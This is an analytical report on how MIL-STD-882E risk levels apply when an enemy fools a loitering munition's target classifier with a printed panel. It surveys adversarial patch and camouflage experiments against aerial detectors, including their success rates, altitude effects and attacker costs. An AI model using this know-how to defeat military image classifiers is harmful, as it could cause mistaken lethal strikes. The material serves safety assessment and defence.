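| The operator judges the image independently | 2 | 1 | Serious |
| The operator relies on the classifier's label | Arguably 1 | 1 | High on the stricter reading, otherwise Serious |
| The link is lost before the dive | 1 | 1 | High |

Counting barriers ignores how reliable each one is. The munition's operators miss one mistaken attack in four, yet they count as much as a mechanical lock that fails once in a million uses. The method also assumes that barriers fail independently. This may be true of chance faults, but an opponent can look for a pattern that defeats several barriers together. If the program added an image filter, it could claim two barriers and a Medium rating. But a panel designed to both pass the filter and fool the classifier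 would leave the operator as the only barrier, so the rating should return to Serious.

### Is an enemy attack "credible off-nominal" operation?

Table B-I applies to a defect in software design or implementation that occurs "during normal or credible off-nominal operations or tests". A contractor could object that the classifier has no defect because it works as designed and other classifiers have similar weaknesses. But elsewhere Appendix B calls for engineers to identify software that "does not respond appropriately to system stimuli", and a panel in front of the camera is a stimulus. The appendix also treats a design that fails its safety requirements as a contribution to risk, so the objection would be weaker if the program had written a requirement about deceptive patterns at the start.

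The standard defines neither "credible" nor "off-nominal". Engineers normally use "off-nominal" for conditions outside the expected range, such as a failed sensor or an unusually violent storm. Someone who favours the exclusion reading would say that the phrase covers equipment failures and extreme weather, and that deliberate attacks are a security matter.

But enemies have always used camouflage and decoys, so a weapon that faces deception in combat is operating in the conditions it was bought for. Nagy warns that "we can always expect surprises in warfare" and that unanticipated inputs can make AI models fail badly. On this view, an attack with a panel is at least credible and may be part of normal operation. Credibility also depends on how hard the attack is to carry out, and an enemy can put up a panel far more easily than it can poison the program's training data.

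The panel fits the ordinary meaning of the phrase. Read literally, the phrase's last two words would also cover the defect simply because it occurred during the program's tests, whether or not an enemy would ever use a panel. That reading is probably too broad, because testers can create conditions that would never arise in the field, and the drafters more likely had in mind tests of normal and credible conditions. Whether the phrase covers an attack that required access to the program's own computers would be more open to dispute.

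Once someone has judged the attack credible, Table B-I gives a risk level without using a probability. The level is the same whether an enemy sets out panels on one flight in ten or one in ten thousand. This helps a program that can't estimate the attempt rate, but deciding whether the attack is credible still requires a rough yes-or-no judgement of likelihood.

The level also describes only the software's contribution. A diagram in Appendix B combines it with the contributions of hardware and operators, and the total goes into the usual matrix of severity and probability. The rule on risk acceptance refers to that matrix and to the table on missing tasks, not to Table B-I, so the official who signs for the panel still needs a probability letter. *Weapons Systems Safety when Deploying AI Technology* (2021), a Naval Postgraduate School summary of research for the Navy, identified a need for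 guidance on the likelihood of unwanted events in such systems.

### Level-of-rigor tasks for machine learning

MIL-STD-882E refers programs to the *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* for details of the tasks. According to DeLuca and Vega, a separate engineering instruction also directs a program's lead systems engineer to use the handbook. It dates from 2010, before image classifiers based on large neural networks became common. Navy and Army safety offices have since begun to adapt the tasks.

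The Navy started first. Edwards (2021) described its weapons-safety office, the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, as trying to get ahead of the acquisition cycle on AI. The office paid for a two-year project in which Nagy's team worked through the development of a small AI system, two robots that delivered packages with the help of a route planner. The team designed the architecture, wrote the code and generated training data by simulation, and at each stage it noted the questions a safety reviewer should ask.

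The result was fourteen level-of-rigor tasks across five stages: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. These correspond closely to the work that MIL-STD-882E requires at index 1. According to Green, which of the fourteen tasks a program applies depends on how much confidence it needs in the AI function. Each task consists of questions for developers, such as whether the training data match the conditions of the mission and whether a human could supervise the function.

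Some of the tasks produce numbers. In one, the team ranks the features that matter most in operation and compares the ranking with how often each feature appears in the training data. A worked example scored 8.3 out of 10. The comparison could expose a classifier that had seen too few trucks from above. It would be unlikely to expose the panel, because it checks the training data against conditions the team expects, and an opponent looks for others.

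Nagy states that adversarial machine learning "is not considered a system safety issue", although it affects confidence in the model. Nagy still tells reviewers to ask how an adversary could exploit the deployed model. If attacks are a concern, the developer should provide an analysis, with measurements, of how it is balancing the training set's quality against its vulnerability. A munition program that followed this advice would examine the weakness but might not enter it in the hazard log. Nagy's statement supports the exclusion reading, but the paper gives one engineer's views and disclaims any official position. Green, also a Navy safety engineer, presents the same fourteen tasks and lists adversarial attacks among the causal factors.

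The Army's Aviation and Missile Command has taken a broader approach. Its safety office has begun to revise its software safety regulation for AI, according to Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from the office. The revision covers the criteria for severity and software control, the choice of level of rigor, and how software's contribution to risk is determined. The office expects to review AI systems up to those whose decisions a human can override. The munition belongs in that group only while its link works.

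Mutuel also recommends system-theoretic process analysis, a method for finding commands that are unsafe in a particular context because they are given, not given, given at the wrong time or kept up for too long. With the panel, the attack command is unsafe because the munition issues it against a truck, and the abort command is unsafe because the operator doesn't give it. The method covers hazards that don't result from a failure, so engineers could analyse the panel without first agreeing that the classifier is defective. It produces requirements and test cases, but not a probability.

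The briefing leaves "bad actors" off its list of stakeholders, meaning the people whose losses the engineers are trying to prevent. The analysis can still cover attacks, and the briefing's diagrams of the systems under study show threats separately.

Joint-level work has gone beyond the unfinished criticality matrix in draft revision F. Green reported that updates under discussion in August 2023 might include level-of-rigor tasks for AI and a plan for managing safety data. Neither is in the 2023 edition of the standard.

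The Department of Defense's more recent *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025) covers the test and evaluation of AI-enabled systems in general. It recommends involving testers from the beginning of development, and warns that AI systems change so quickly that evaluators may be unable to generalize from a particular test. The 40% figure for the munition, for example, may no longer hold once the developers retrain the classifier.

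SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026) comes closer to adversarial testing. SERC, the Systems Engineering Research Center, is a group of universities that does research for the department. The report calls for "optimization-based falsification", in which testers use a search algorithm to look for conditions that break a safety assumption. An opponent could use a similar search to design a panel. But the report is a research recommendation and does not add to the tasks MIL-STD-882E requires. A munition program could do all the adversarial testing Directive 3000.09 requires and still have no agreed way to turn the results into a software risk level.

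## Why is likelihood hard to state when an opponent decides whether to attack?

The official who accepts the risk of the panel needs a probability letter to go with severity category 1. For an accident, engineers can often get one by counting. For the farmer's striped tarpaulin, the program could count similar tarpaulins in aerial photographs, and the count would stay roughly right after fielding because farmers don't choose tarpaulins with the classifier in mind. An enemy would put out panels because of the classifier, so the number of panels depends on a decision that the enemy may not have made yet and may change once the munition is in use.

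### Three factors

The chance of a mishap on one flight is the product of three factors:

attempt rate × chance that the attack works × chance that nothing stops the harm.

The attempt rate is the chance that an opponent tries to exploit the weakness in a given use of the system. The product of the other two factors is the attack-conditional probability, the chance of a mishap if the opponent does try. For the munition, this is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10.

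Testers can estimate the rates of wrong labels and missed aborts by putting up a panel, flying over it many times and counting each. They can't estimate the attempt rate this way, because it depends on what the enemy knows, wants and believes about the defence, rather than on the munition. An enemy who has never heard of the trick won't try it. A force that hopes to discredit the Americans by getting them to kill civilians has more use for the panel than one that only wants to protect its launchers. An enemy who believes that operators abort nearly every mistaken attack may not bother with panels, even if the belief is wrong.

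### From attempt rate to risk level

Appendix A of MIL-STD-882E includes sample numerical probability levels. The appendix is only guidance, but a program that uses numbers must document how it defines them. The last column below shows the sample levels applied to the munition, on the assumptions that it makes one pass over one vehicle per flight and that every mistaken strike kills someone.

| Probability level | Chance of a mishap | Risk level if Catastrophic | Attempt rate that gives this level for the munition |
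|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | 0.1 or more | High | 1 (every flight) |
| Probable (B) | 0.01 to under 0.1 | High | 0.1 to under 1 |
| Occasional (C) | 0.001 to under 0.01 | High | 0.01 to under 0.1 |
| Remote (D) | 0.000001 to under 0.001 | Serious | 0.00001 to under 0.01 |
| Improbable (E) | Under 0.000001 | Medium | Under 0.00001 |

Suppose intelligence analysts put the attempt rate at 0.05, or one flight in twenty. The chance of a mishap is then 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, which is Occasional, and the risk is High. If they say 0.005, the chance is 0.0005, which is Remote, and the risk is Serious. If they say one in a million, the chance is 0.0000001, which is Improbable, and the risk is Medium. The test results are the same in all three cases, but the decision would go to a different official in each, and the user representative would have to concur only in the first two. If half the vehicles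 were empty, the chance of a death would halve, but the three risk levels would stay the same.

The sample levels are broad, so the analysts only need to say whether the enemy would use a panel on at least one flight in 100 and, if not, whether it would do so on at least one in 100,000. The analysts may be able to answer the first question during a war. It is hard to see what evidence could answer the second, because the munition might never fly 100,000 times.

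Changing the estimated attempt rate is also a much easier way to lower the rating than engineering. At an attempt rate of 0.05, the program can bring the risk down from High to Serious by cutting the attack-conditional probability from 0.10 to below 0.02. If operators did no better than before, the panel would have to work in fewer than 8% of passes instead of 40%, which could take years of retraining and may not be possible. The program would get the same rating without changing the munition if analysts lowered their estimate of the attempt rate from one flight in twenty to slightly under one in a hundred. Even without bad faith, a program office under pressure to field the munition will find the lower estimate easier to believe, and it has no test that could prove the estimate wrong.

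A program must also choose how to measure exposure. Appendix A describes frequency as the number of mishaps divided by an amount of exposure, which can be the life of one item, missile firings, flight hours, years of service or another measure. The munition destroys itself, so one attack flight is roughly its whole life. A reusable armed drone with the same 0.0005 chance of a mishap per flight and 200 flights in its life would have about a 0.095 chance of a mishap over that life. This would put its likelihood at the Probable level and make the risk High instead of Serious.

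Changing the unit of likelihood is mostly arithmetic for accidents, but it can hide the danger of attacks because attempts are likely to cluster in time. If the drone spent most of its life on peacetime patrols, when nobody puts out panels, its average attempt rate would be low even if the enemy used panels during half of its combat flights.

### Why an average misleads

Suppose American forces expect to fly the munition 1,000 times. If each flight has an independent 5% chance of meeting a panel, they will meet about 50 panels and make about 5 mistaken strikes.

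Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that the enemy learns the trick, and that an enemy who learns it uses it every time. If the enemy doesn't learn it, there are no mistaken strikes. If it does, the munition meets a panel on all 1,000 flights and makes about 100 mistaken strikes. The average is 0.05 × 100, which is again 5.

| | Attempts independent on each flight | Enemy learns the trick or doesn't |
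|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistaken strikes | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of none | Under 1% | 95% |
| Chance of more than 50 | Practically zero | About 5% |
| Rating | 1C, High | 1C, High |

Both cases get the same rating because a program that works from averages enters 0.005 per flight for each, and the severity scale treats 100 deaths the same as one. But an official might reasonably decide differently about the two. In the first case, at least one mistaken strike is almost certain and the total will probably be near five, so the official can weigh that harm against what the munition achieves. In the second, the munition will most likely cause no harm of this kind, but it could cause a disaster that ends its use and perhaps the campaign.

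The second case is also closer to how an adversarial weakness behaves. A cracked seal affects only one munition, but every munition in the fleet runs the same classifier, so a panel that works against one will work about as well against the rest. The attempts are also linked, because an enemy who learns of an easy trick that works has little reason to use it on only one flight in twenty. Most of the uncertainty about the attempt rate is therefore about whether the enemy knows the trick, and this affects all the flights together.

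*Managing Inherent Risk* distinguishes event-level risk, which concerns one specific harm, from aggregated risk, which covers one or more systems over a longer time and a wider area. It also cites a warning from Koopman and Widen's work on automated driving that a developer who manages only aggregated risk can end up with a "risk subsidy", where the overall balance looks good but the system still behaves unacceptably under particular conditions. For the munition, that condition is an enemy who knows about the panel.

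Real cases would fall somewhere between the two columns. The enemy might learn the trick halfway through the war, or only some of its units might use it. American forces might also notice. In the bad case, the third mistaken strike would come after about 30 flights on average. If commanders grounded the munition at that point, there would be 3 mistaken strikes instead of 100. This depends on someone quickly recognizing that the strikes were mistakes and that panels caused them.

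A clean record is also weaker evidence when the danger is that the enemy will learn the trick, because the enemy may not have learned it yet. If the rate of mistaken strikes were steady, the program could fairly conclude after 1,000 flights without one that an estimate of 0.005 was too high.

### The argument over terrorism risk

Risk analysts have already argued at length about whether anyone can put a probability on an opponent's decision. The occasion was terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to decide which threats to guard against, and several of the methods it and others adopted rest on the formula

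risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat is the probability of an attack, which for the munition is the attempt rate. Vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, which is the munition's attack-conditional probability. Consequence is the harm from a successful attack, which corresponds to the severity category.

DHS's 2006 assessment of bioterrorism took this approach furthest. The National Research Council reviewed it in 2008 at the department's request. A chapter of that review, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, reports that DHS borrowed its method from studies of nuclear reactor accidents. DHS drew an event tree, a diagram in which each branching point is an uncertain event and each branch has a probability. The tree covered 28 biological agents and had 17 stages, beginning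 with how often terrorists would start an attack, then their choice of target and agent, and continuing through production, transport and release. Experts supplied the probabilities. DHS treated every choice by a terrorist as a random event, the way a reactor study treats a stuck valve.

The review committee's main objection was that terrorists choose their targets and methods for the harm they expect to cause, whereas in the DHS model the probability of a choice did not depend on its consequences. In another chapter of the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the committee recommended that DHS also try models of terrorists as intelligent adversaries, "in addition to using event trees". One proposal kept the tree but replaced each of the terrorist's random events with a decision, for which the model selects the option with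 the most expected damage. This version dropped the attack frequency stage because the committee considered it one of the two most problematic stages. In another proposal, the defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is in place.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that the formula's three terms may be correlated, so multiplying them as if they were independent can give the wrong answer. The risks it produces can't simply be added together, and a list of risk scores doesn't show how best to spend a defence budget. Cox also argued that analysts can get ambiguous or mistaken results if they assign probabilities directly to an intelligent opponent's actions without modelling how that opponent pursues its goals.

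In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the probabilistic approach. Their central claim was that every probability is conditional on what the analyst currently knows. They saw no fundamental difference between an engineer giving a valve a 1% chance of sticking and an intelligence analyst giving a group a 1% chance of attacking, because both estimates describe a state of knowledge. They considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, but called adaptation by terrorists a major challenge and presented game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, as one of several additional tools.

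### Estimates that an attacker can defeat

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives the most detailed reply. Some of its examples depend on the attacker learning the defender's estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them and the bottom two because they will probably fail. The attacker then chooses the third, whichever attack the experts ranked there. An unsure attacker might instead choose whichever attack the defender's analysis identifies as most likely to succeed, so the experts would be right even if they had ranked the attacks at random.

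Another of their examples applies even if the defender keeps its estimates secret. An attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts them to 200,000 whichever plan the attacker uses. In a simple analysis, the attacker will choose plan B because it is more likely to succeed, so the defender should prepare heavily for plan B.

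But suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses B, and a 40% chance that it won't, in which case the attacker falls back on A. Preparing only for B saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives. Preparing lightly for both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The simple analysis used correct success rates but led to the worse defence because it left out what the attacker could learn. The probability of plan A is 0, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on what research the attacker can do, and the defender doesn't know enough to tell which.

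According to Brown and Cox, two of their critics then wrote to the journal that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that other methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim.

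Both answers are correct but limited. An invented example can show that the formula sometimes fails, but not how often it fails in practice or by how much. In the example above, the worse defence still saves 94% as many lives as the better one.

The two sides also disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn. Doing so would produce a probability conditional on current knowledge, which is what Ezell and colleagues want. The two sides still disagree about whether experts can supply the threat number directly or have to derive it from a model of the attacker's choices. The critics have the better case here, because a number supplied directly does not show how it should change when the defence changes.

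However, the critical works shouldn't count as independent confirmations of each other. Brown helped develop the three-step model for the Council's review. He also co-wrote *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), a commentary that publicized the committee's findings.

### What carries over to a weapon program

The objection about knowledge applies here almost unchanged. The munition's program office doesn't know whether the enemy has captured a munition, trained a similar classifier or noticed an odd strike near a striped awning. *Managing Inherent Risk* calls the risk from external threats extremely hard to calculate, because outsiders can only partly observe those threats and must predict what other people will do. The paper is describing the threats a weapon is built to counter, but the same reasons apply to attacks on the weapon's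 own software.

Cox's point about correlation also applies here and affects the two factors that testers can measure. Suppose the munition's results came from 400 passes over a vehicle with a panel, divided as follows.

| Conditions | Passes | Classifier reports a launcher | Operator fails to abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 100 | 85 | 34 |
| All other conditions | 300 | 75 | 6 |
| Total | 400 | 160 | 40 |

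The totals give 40% and 25%, so 10 passes in 100 end in a mistaken attack. In low sun the number rises to 34, because the panel fools the classifier more often and operators looking at a poor image miss more of the mistakes. The 10% figure applies to an enemy who chooses conditions the way the testers did, but one who has worked out the effect of low sun will put up panels only at dawn and dusk. With an attempt rate of 0.005, the chance of a mishap is then 0.005 × 0.34 = 0.0017 instead of 0.0005, and the risk is High instead of Serious. Brown and Cox make the same point about an attacker who waits for a day when the chance of success is high.

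Adaptation also makes it hard to estimate how much a fix reduces the likelihood. Suppose a new image filter blocks nine panels in ten. The measured attack-conditional probability falls from 0.10 to 0.01, but only for the panels that the testers used, and the enemy may look for a pattern that gets past the filter. The enemy may instead give up on panels because they no longer seem worth the effort. In that case the filter has also lowered the attempt rate, and it reduces the risk more than the tests showed. Accident prevention has no similar deterrent effect, since improving one seal doesn't make other seals less likely to crack.

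The objection about published estimates is weaker for a weapon, because a munition's hazard log is unlikely to be public, whereas terrorists can read about airport security or observe it. The enemy would have to infer the program's estimates from changes in how American forces behave, such as operators suddenly circling twice before every attack.

Most of the objections about budgets don't apply here either. DHS had to divide money among many possible targets, and a list of risk scores is a poor tool for that. But an official who accepts a risk under MIL-STD-882E is deciding about one hazard in one system. The problem returns if the program finds several deceptive patterns and logs each as a separate hazard. Removing one pattern may barely reduce the total risk, because the enemy can switch to another.

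A weapon program can gather more data than the bioterrorism analysts could. Bioterrorist attacks are very rare, but a munition in a long war may fly thousands of times against the same enemy. Intelligence officers can count how often panels appear in the recordings, which would replace some of the guesswork. But these counts only describe what the enemy has done so far, and forecasts based on them can look better than they are. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a crisis-warning system funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its developers found that they could come close to their target of 80% accuracy with simple models that mostly projected recent events forward. Such models miss every new outbreak of conflict, just as an analyst who predicted every day that the enemy would not use panels would be right until the first day it did.

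Brown and Cox go further, citing research by Philip Tetlock to argue that experts predict the actions of other nations and combatants slightly worse than random guessing does. That claim may be too strong to apply to the panel, because Tetlock studied political forecasts, and it is easier to predict that an enemy at war will use a simple trick it knows about than to predict a coup. Analysts may be reasonably good at estimating what a well-informed enemy would do but bad at estimating when the enemy will become well informed.

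The Council's remedy is the hardest part to transfer to MIL-STD-882E. If the program drops attack frequency, as one of the committee's models does, it assumes that the enemy always tries. The attempt rate becomes 1, so the chance of a mishap is 0.10, and the panel is rated Frequent and High. Any other weakness that could kill someone would also be High if an attack had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the death. A panel that costs a few dollars would get the same risk level as doctored training data that an enemy could insert only with a spy inside the contractor. The committee called its three-step model very conservative and considered that good management. But its models were meant to compare defences, where it doesn't matter much if every threat looks bad. In MIL-STD-882E, the risk level determines who must sign, and if every exploitable weakness is High, the level doesn't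 help a senior official tell them apart.

The worst-case assumption also covers what the enemy wants. In the Council's models, the attacker wants to maximize exactly what the defender wants to minimize. If the attacker wants something else, the defender does better than the model predicts, according to the National Academies chapter. An enemy who cares mainly about saving launchers will be content to put panels beside empty trucks and let the munitions destroy them. No one dies in that case, so the true chance of a Catastrophic mishap would be lower than calculated.

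A practical consideration favours Ezell and colleagues, because an official has to accept or refuse the risk before troops use the munition and can't wait until someone has settled how to model the enemy. Using the standard's verbal descriptions instead of numbers doesn't avoid guessing at the enemy's intentions. An engineer who chooses "unlikely, but possible" over "likely to occur sometime" because the enemy probably won't bother with panels has still estimated the attempt rate. Without a number, a reviewer will find it harder to see what the engineer assumed or to check it against later intelligence.

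## What is known about how often attacks on military AI succeed?

Researchers have often measured what happens when someone puts a deceptive pattern in front of an image detector, but rarely how often anyone tries. Most published figures therefore correspond to only one of the three factors behind the chance of a mishap, the chance that the attack works (40% for the munition). The experiments below had no operator who could abort, so they cannot be used to check the 25%.

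Most of the experiments also tested the opposite error, using patterns meant to hide a vehicle, whereas the panel makes a launcher appear where there is none. Hiding a vehicle only requires lowering the detector's confidence. The panel has to push the classifier towards one particular wrong label, which is usually harder, so success rates for hiding may overstate how often the panel would work.

### Printed patterns on real cars

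Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran one of the first outdoor tests from the air, in Australia, and described it in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They trained a common detector, YOLOv3, to find cars from above, then designed patterns to make it miss them, assuming the attacker had complete knowledge of the detector. They printed the patterns on coated paper, either as a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the car's roof or as strips to lay on the ground around the car. They filmed three cars from a tenth-floor balcony, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres.

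The detector gives each possible car a score between 0 and 1 for how confident it is that something is there. The patterns lowered the average score by between 25% and 80%, depending on the car, the light and the type of pattern. (The paper's text puts the upper figure at 85%, but its table supports only 80%.) The team used a detection threshold of 0.5, so a lower score isn't always a miss. If a car scores 0.9 without a pattern, a 25% cut leaves about 0.68 and the car is still detected, but an 80% cut leaves 0.18 and the detector misses it.

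The patterns lowered scores more on a computer than outdoors. When the team pasted the roof pattern into photographs of the car park, scores fell by 88% on average. On the three real cars in the same car park, they fell by 25%, 49% and 79%. The strips beat the roof sheet on the computer but did worse outdoors.

Some of the outdoor effect may have come simply from covering part of the car. In the computer tests, random patterns cut the scores by 22% to 51%. The team reports no outdoor test with random patterns, so this effect can't be subtracted from the results for the real cars.

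*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports new computer tests, but it credits its table of outdoor results to Du and colleagues, and the frame counts match exactly. Citing both papers as evidence of outdoor success would therefore count the same three cars twice. Woo and Lee usefully conclude from the comparison that testers shouldn't judge an aerial detector's robustness by computer tests alone.

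### How height and printing weaken a pattern

The most careful recent work is *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* by Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), who simulated a drone looking down at vehicles with a two-metre decal on top. They limited the decal to colours their printer could produce and detail a camera could still see from the air. They compared each result with that of a control decal of the same size that wasn't designed for the attack.

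The decals caused four detectors, which draw a box around each vehicle, to miss between 3% and 7% of vehicles, but between half and nine-tenths of that effect also occurred with the controls. The decals worked better against some segmentation models, which label every pixel in an image, although the results varied widely between models.

The decal succeeded in 69% of cases against one segmentation model that the attackers knew completely, when the camera was 19 to 30 metres up and looked almost straight down. It succeeded in less than 4% of cases from 50 to 63 metres. The success rate also fell as the view became more slanted, reaching zero beyond 60 degrees from the vertical. The tests used only three vehicles, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the steep decline.

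In another test, researchers designed a separate printable pattern for each of 24 images, and every pattern succeeded. A single printable decal that had to work on all vehicles succeeded on 42% of the same images. The lower figure is more relevant in the field because an enemy who puts out a panel can't choose the munition's exact height, angle and lighting.

The team also tested printed decals physically and found no sign that the attack carried over from simulation. But the test was small. Its results are consistent with any true success rate from zero to 13.3%, including the 12.1% that the simulation predicted, so an assessor could not cite it as proof that printed decals fail.

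### The RAND study of 2022

In 2022, the main question was whether attacks on military AI were practical at all. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined it that year in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, written for RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government. In their scenario, American forces used cameras, radar and intercepted communications to search for a valuable enemy asset, while the enemy tried to hide it from the AI that processed the data.

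In a camera test, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep through high desert, with and without printed patterns, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They gave the attacker complete knowledge of three detectors. On a computer, the patterns cut detection to nearly zero. Outdoors, the patterns confused the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve the design. The researchers concluded that a pattern might have to be the size of a football field to work from realistic surveillance distances.

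They also pointed out that video gives a detector many chances. Even if a pattern worked in 99% of frames, the detector would still recognize a moving vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. That is reassuring for a force looking for a hidden vehicle, but less so for the munition, where the danger is a false launcher and a few wrong frames could be enough to start an attack. A published rate per frame also can't simply replace the munition's 40%, which counts whole passes, because the conversion depends on how many frames the munition needs before it commits to an attack.

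In the simulated radar test, the team added small metal reflectors to images of military vehicles, and a detector's score for finding and naming the vehicles fell from 57% to 32%. After the team retrained the detector on such images, its score against this attack recovered to 56%.

In the communications test, a specially designed attack reduced the system's accuracy at identifying speakers from 82% to 70%, while simply lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. An enemy who can use such a simple method has little reason to design an attack specifically for the AI.

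Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Department of Defense than academic research implies. They stated that the study covered only hiding, and they left decoys and other ways to cause false detections for later work. The panel causes false detections, so a program manager who cited the RAND study to dismiss it would be relying on a conclusion about a different kind of attack.

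Later work has mostly supported the study's main observation. Shrestha and colleagues found a similar decline with height, using newer models and better controls. Height is only a rough guide, because an attack's success depends on how many pixels the pattern fills, which also varies with the lens, the sensor and the size of the pattern. The Australian results from 40 and 60 metres therefore do not necessarily contradict RAND's limit of 30.

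A panel that has no effect while a loitering munition circles at 300 metres may start to work during the dive, when the camera is close. By then the munition has normally chosen its target, so a panel that works only at short range would rarely trigger an attack. The tests on the munition would therefore need to record the height at which each wrong label first appeared.

### Military vehicles and camouflage

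Public images of camouflaged military equipment are scarce, and pictures of parked family cars are a poor substitute. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) reports finding camouflaged examples of only seven of the 15 types of military vehicle in its test set. For multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to work against more than one kind of sensor, it reports finding 69 images of four types. Most of the camouflaged pictures were taken close up and from the ground, so the vehicles are easy to see and the difficulty is telling one type from another. Such a collection can show whether ordinary camouflage causes a wrong label, but not how a drone's classifier would perform against an enemy who had studied it.

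"Real-world" tests can also use scale models rather than full-size vehicles. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports tests with patterns printed on 1:24-scale model cars.

Two papers from June 2026 propose camouflage for hiding people, and both report that their patterns reduce detection. *VFACamou* (2026) describes patterned clothing meant to keep working as a drone changes height and angle. It says earlier designs are weak in this respect and many existing patterns are easy for humans to spot. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) raises a similar objection to conspicuous patterns and proposes ones in fixed palettes that look like ordinary woodland, urban or desert camouflage.

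These designs matter for the third factor as well as the second. An operator who sees a conspicuous panel beside a truck has a reason to hesitate. If the enemy could get the same effect from something that looked like normal netting, the operator would lose that warning, and the share of mistaken attacks that get past the operator could rise above 25%. A program that measured the abort rate with a conspicuous panel should not assume the same rate for a discreet one.

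### DARPA's programs

DARPA has funded two programs on adversarial attacks against AI. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019, supported work on defences and on public tools for testing them. Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) followed in 2025. It aims to build a team that can attack AI-enabled battlefield systems as an enemy would, under realistic conditions.

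The munition's program could get a better estimate than 40% from such an exercise, because the attackers would adapt to what they saw instead of reusing one panel. If operators took part, the exercise could also improve the 25% estimate. But it could not provide an attempt rate, because the organizers decide when the attacks happen.

### Decoys in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine have made heavy use of decoys, including wooden and inflatable copies of launchers, and some have drawn expensive missiles. Where a person watching drone video picked the target, however, the decoy fooled a human, so the case is not evidence about attacks on AI. A good copy of a launcher also differs from the panel because it looks like a launcher to the operator too, which makes the operator much less likely to stop the attack.

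A case closer to machine recognition came in 2023, when satellite photographs showed car tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers at Engels air base. The following year, Schuyler Moore of US Central Command said that tyres on wings make it hard for image-recognition models to identify an aircraft. The Russians were plausibly trying to confuse software, but the photographs show only that someone put the tyres there. To confirm an effect on AI, an analyst would need the weapon's record of the images its sensors captured and how it labelled them, and armies have good reasons to keep such records secret.

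Even so, the decoys are relevant to the attempt rate. They show that armies at war will readily put effort into deceiving enemy sensors when the materials are cheap, but not how often an army would use a pattern aimed at one particular classifier.

### What an attack costs

An enemy is more likely to try an attack that needs few resources. Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle, since Woo and Lee ran all their experiments on a workstation with one consumer graphics card. Du and colleagues published their code.

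Attacks can be effective even when the attacker knows little about the target. In another of the RAND experiments, Zhang and colleagues attacked a simple classifier that sorted small pictures with 73% accuracy. An attacker who knew everything about the classifier cut its accuracy to 8%. One who knew neither its design nor its training data, and had to build a substitute, cut it to 18%. These attacks altered the image files directly, and the researchers warned that results would vary from system to system. With a real munition, the attacker would also have to print the pattern, put it in the right place and find out whether it worked, which is difficult without a captured munition to test it on.

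The enemy may also have easier options. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) warns that attacks that work in academic papers may fail in practice, and that breaking into the computers around an AI model is often more practical for someone with access to them. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the Air Force, judged that ordinary cyber threats often outweigh new threats specific to AI. But it also named camouflage, concealment and deception, which include the panel, as routes that stay open when cyber defences are strong.

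More capable AI models might lower the cost further by writing the attack software for people who lack the skill. None of the experiments described here compares the cost of an attack with and without such help, so they don't show whether this has happened. Such help would reduce only the cost of designing the pattern, not the cost of printing it or learning how the munition reacts.

### What an assessor can claim about the attempt rate

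The closest thing to direct evidence is expert judgement. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a July 2022 workshop with specialists from industry, universities and government. It states that attacks on modern AI had so far occurred mostly in research settings, with some evidence of attacks by real-world hackers. The participants expected attacks to become more frequent, especially where criminals could make money or a state could gain a strategic advantage.

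This supports a claim about direction but gives no number. It is also weak evidence that attempts are rare today, because it is more than four years old and covered AI of every kind, and because an enemy can't attack a military classifier that nobody has fielded yet. A munition in a war is close to the case that worried the participants, since fooling it gives a state an obvious advantage.

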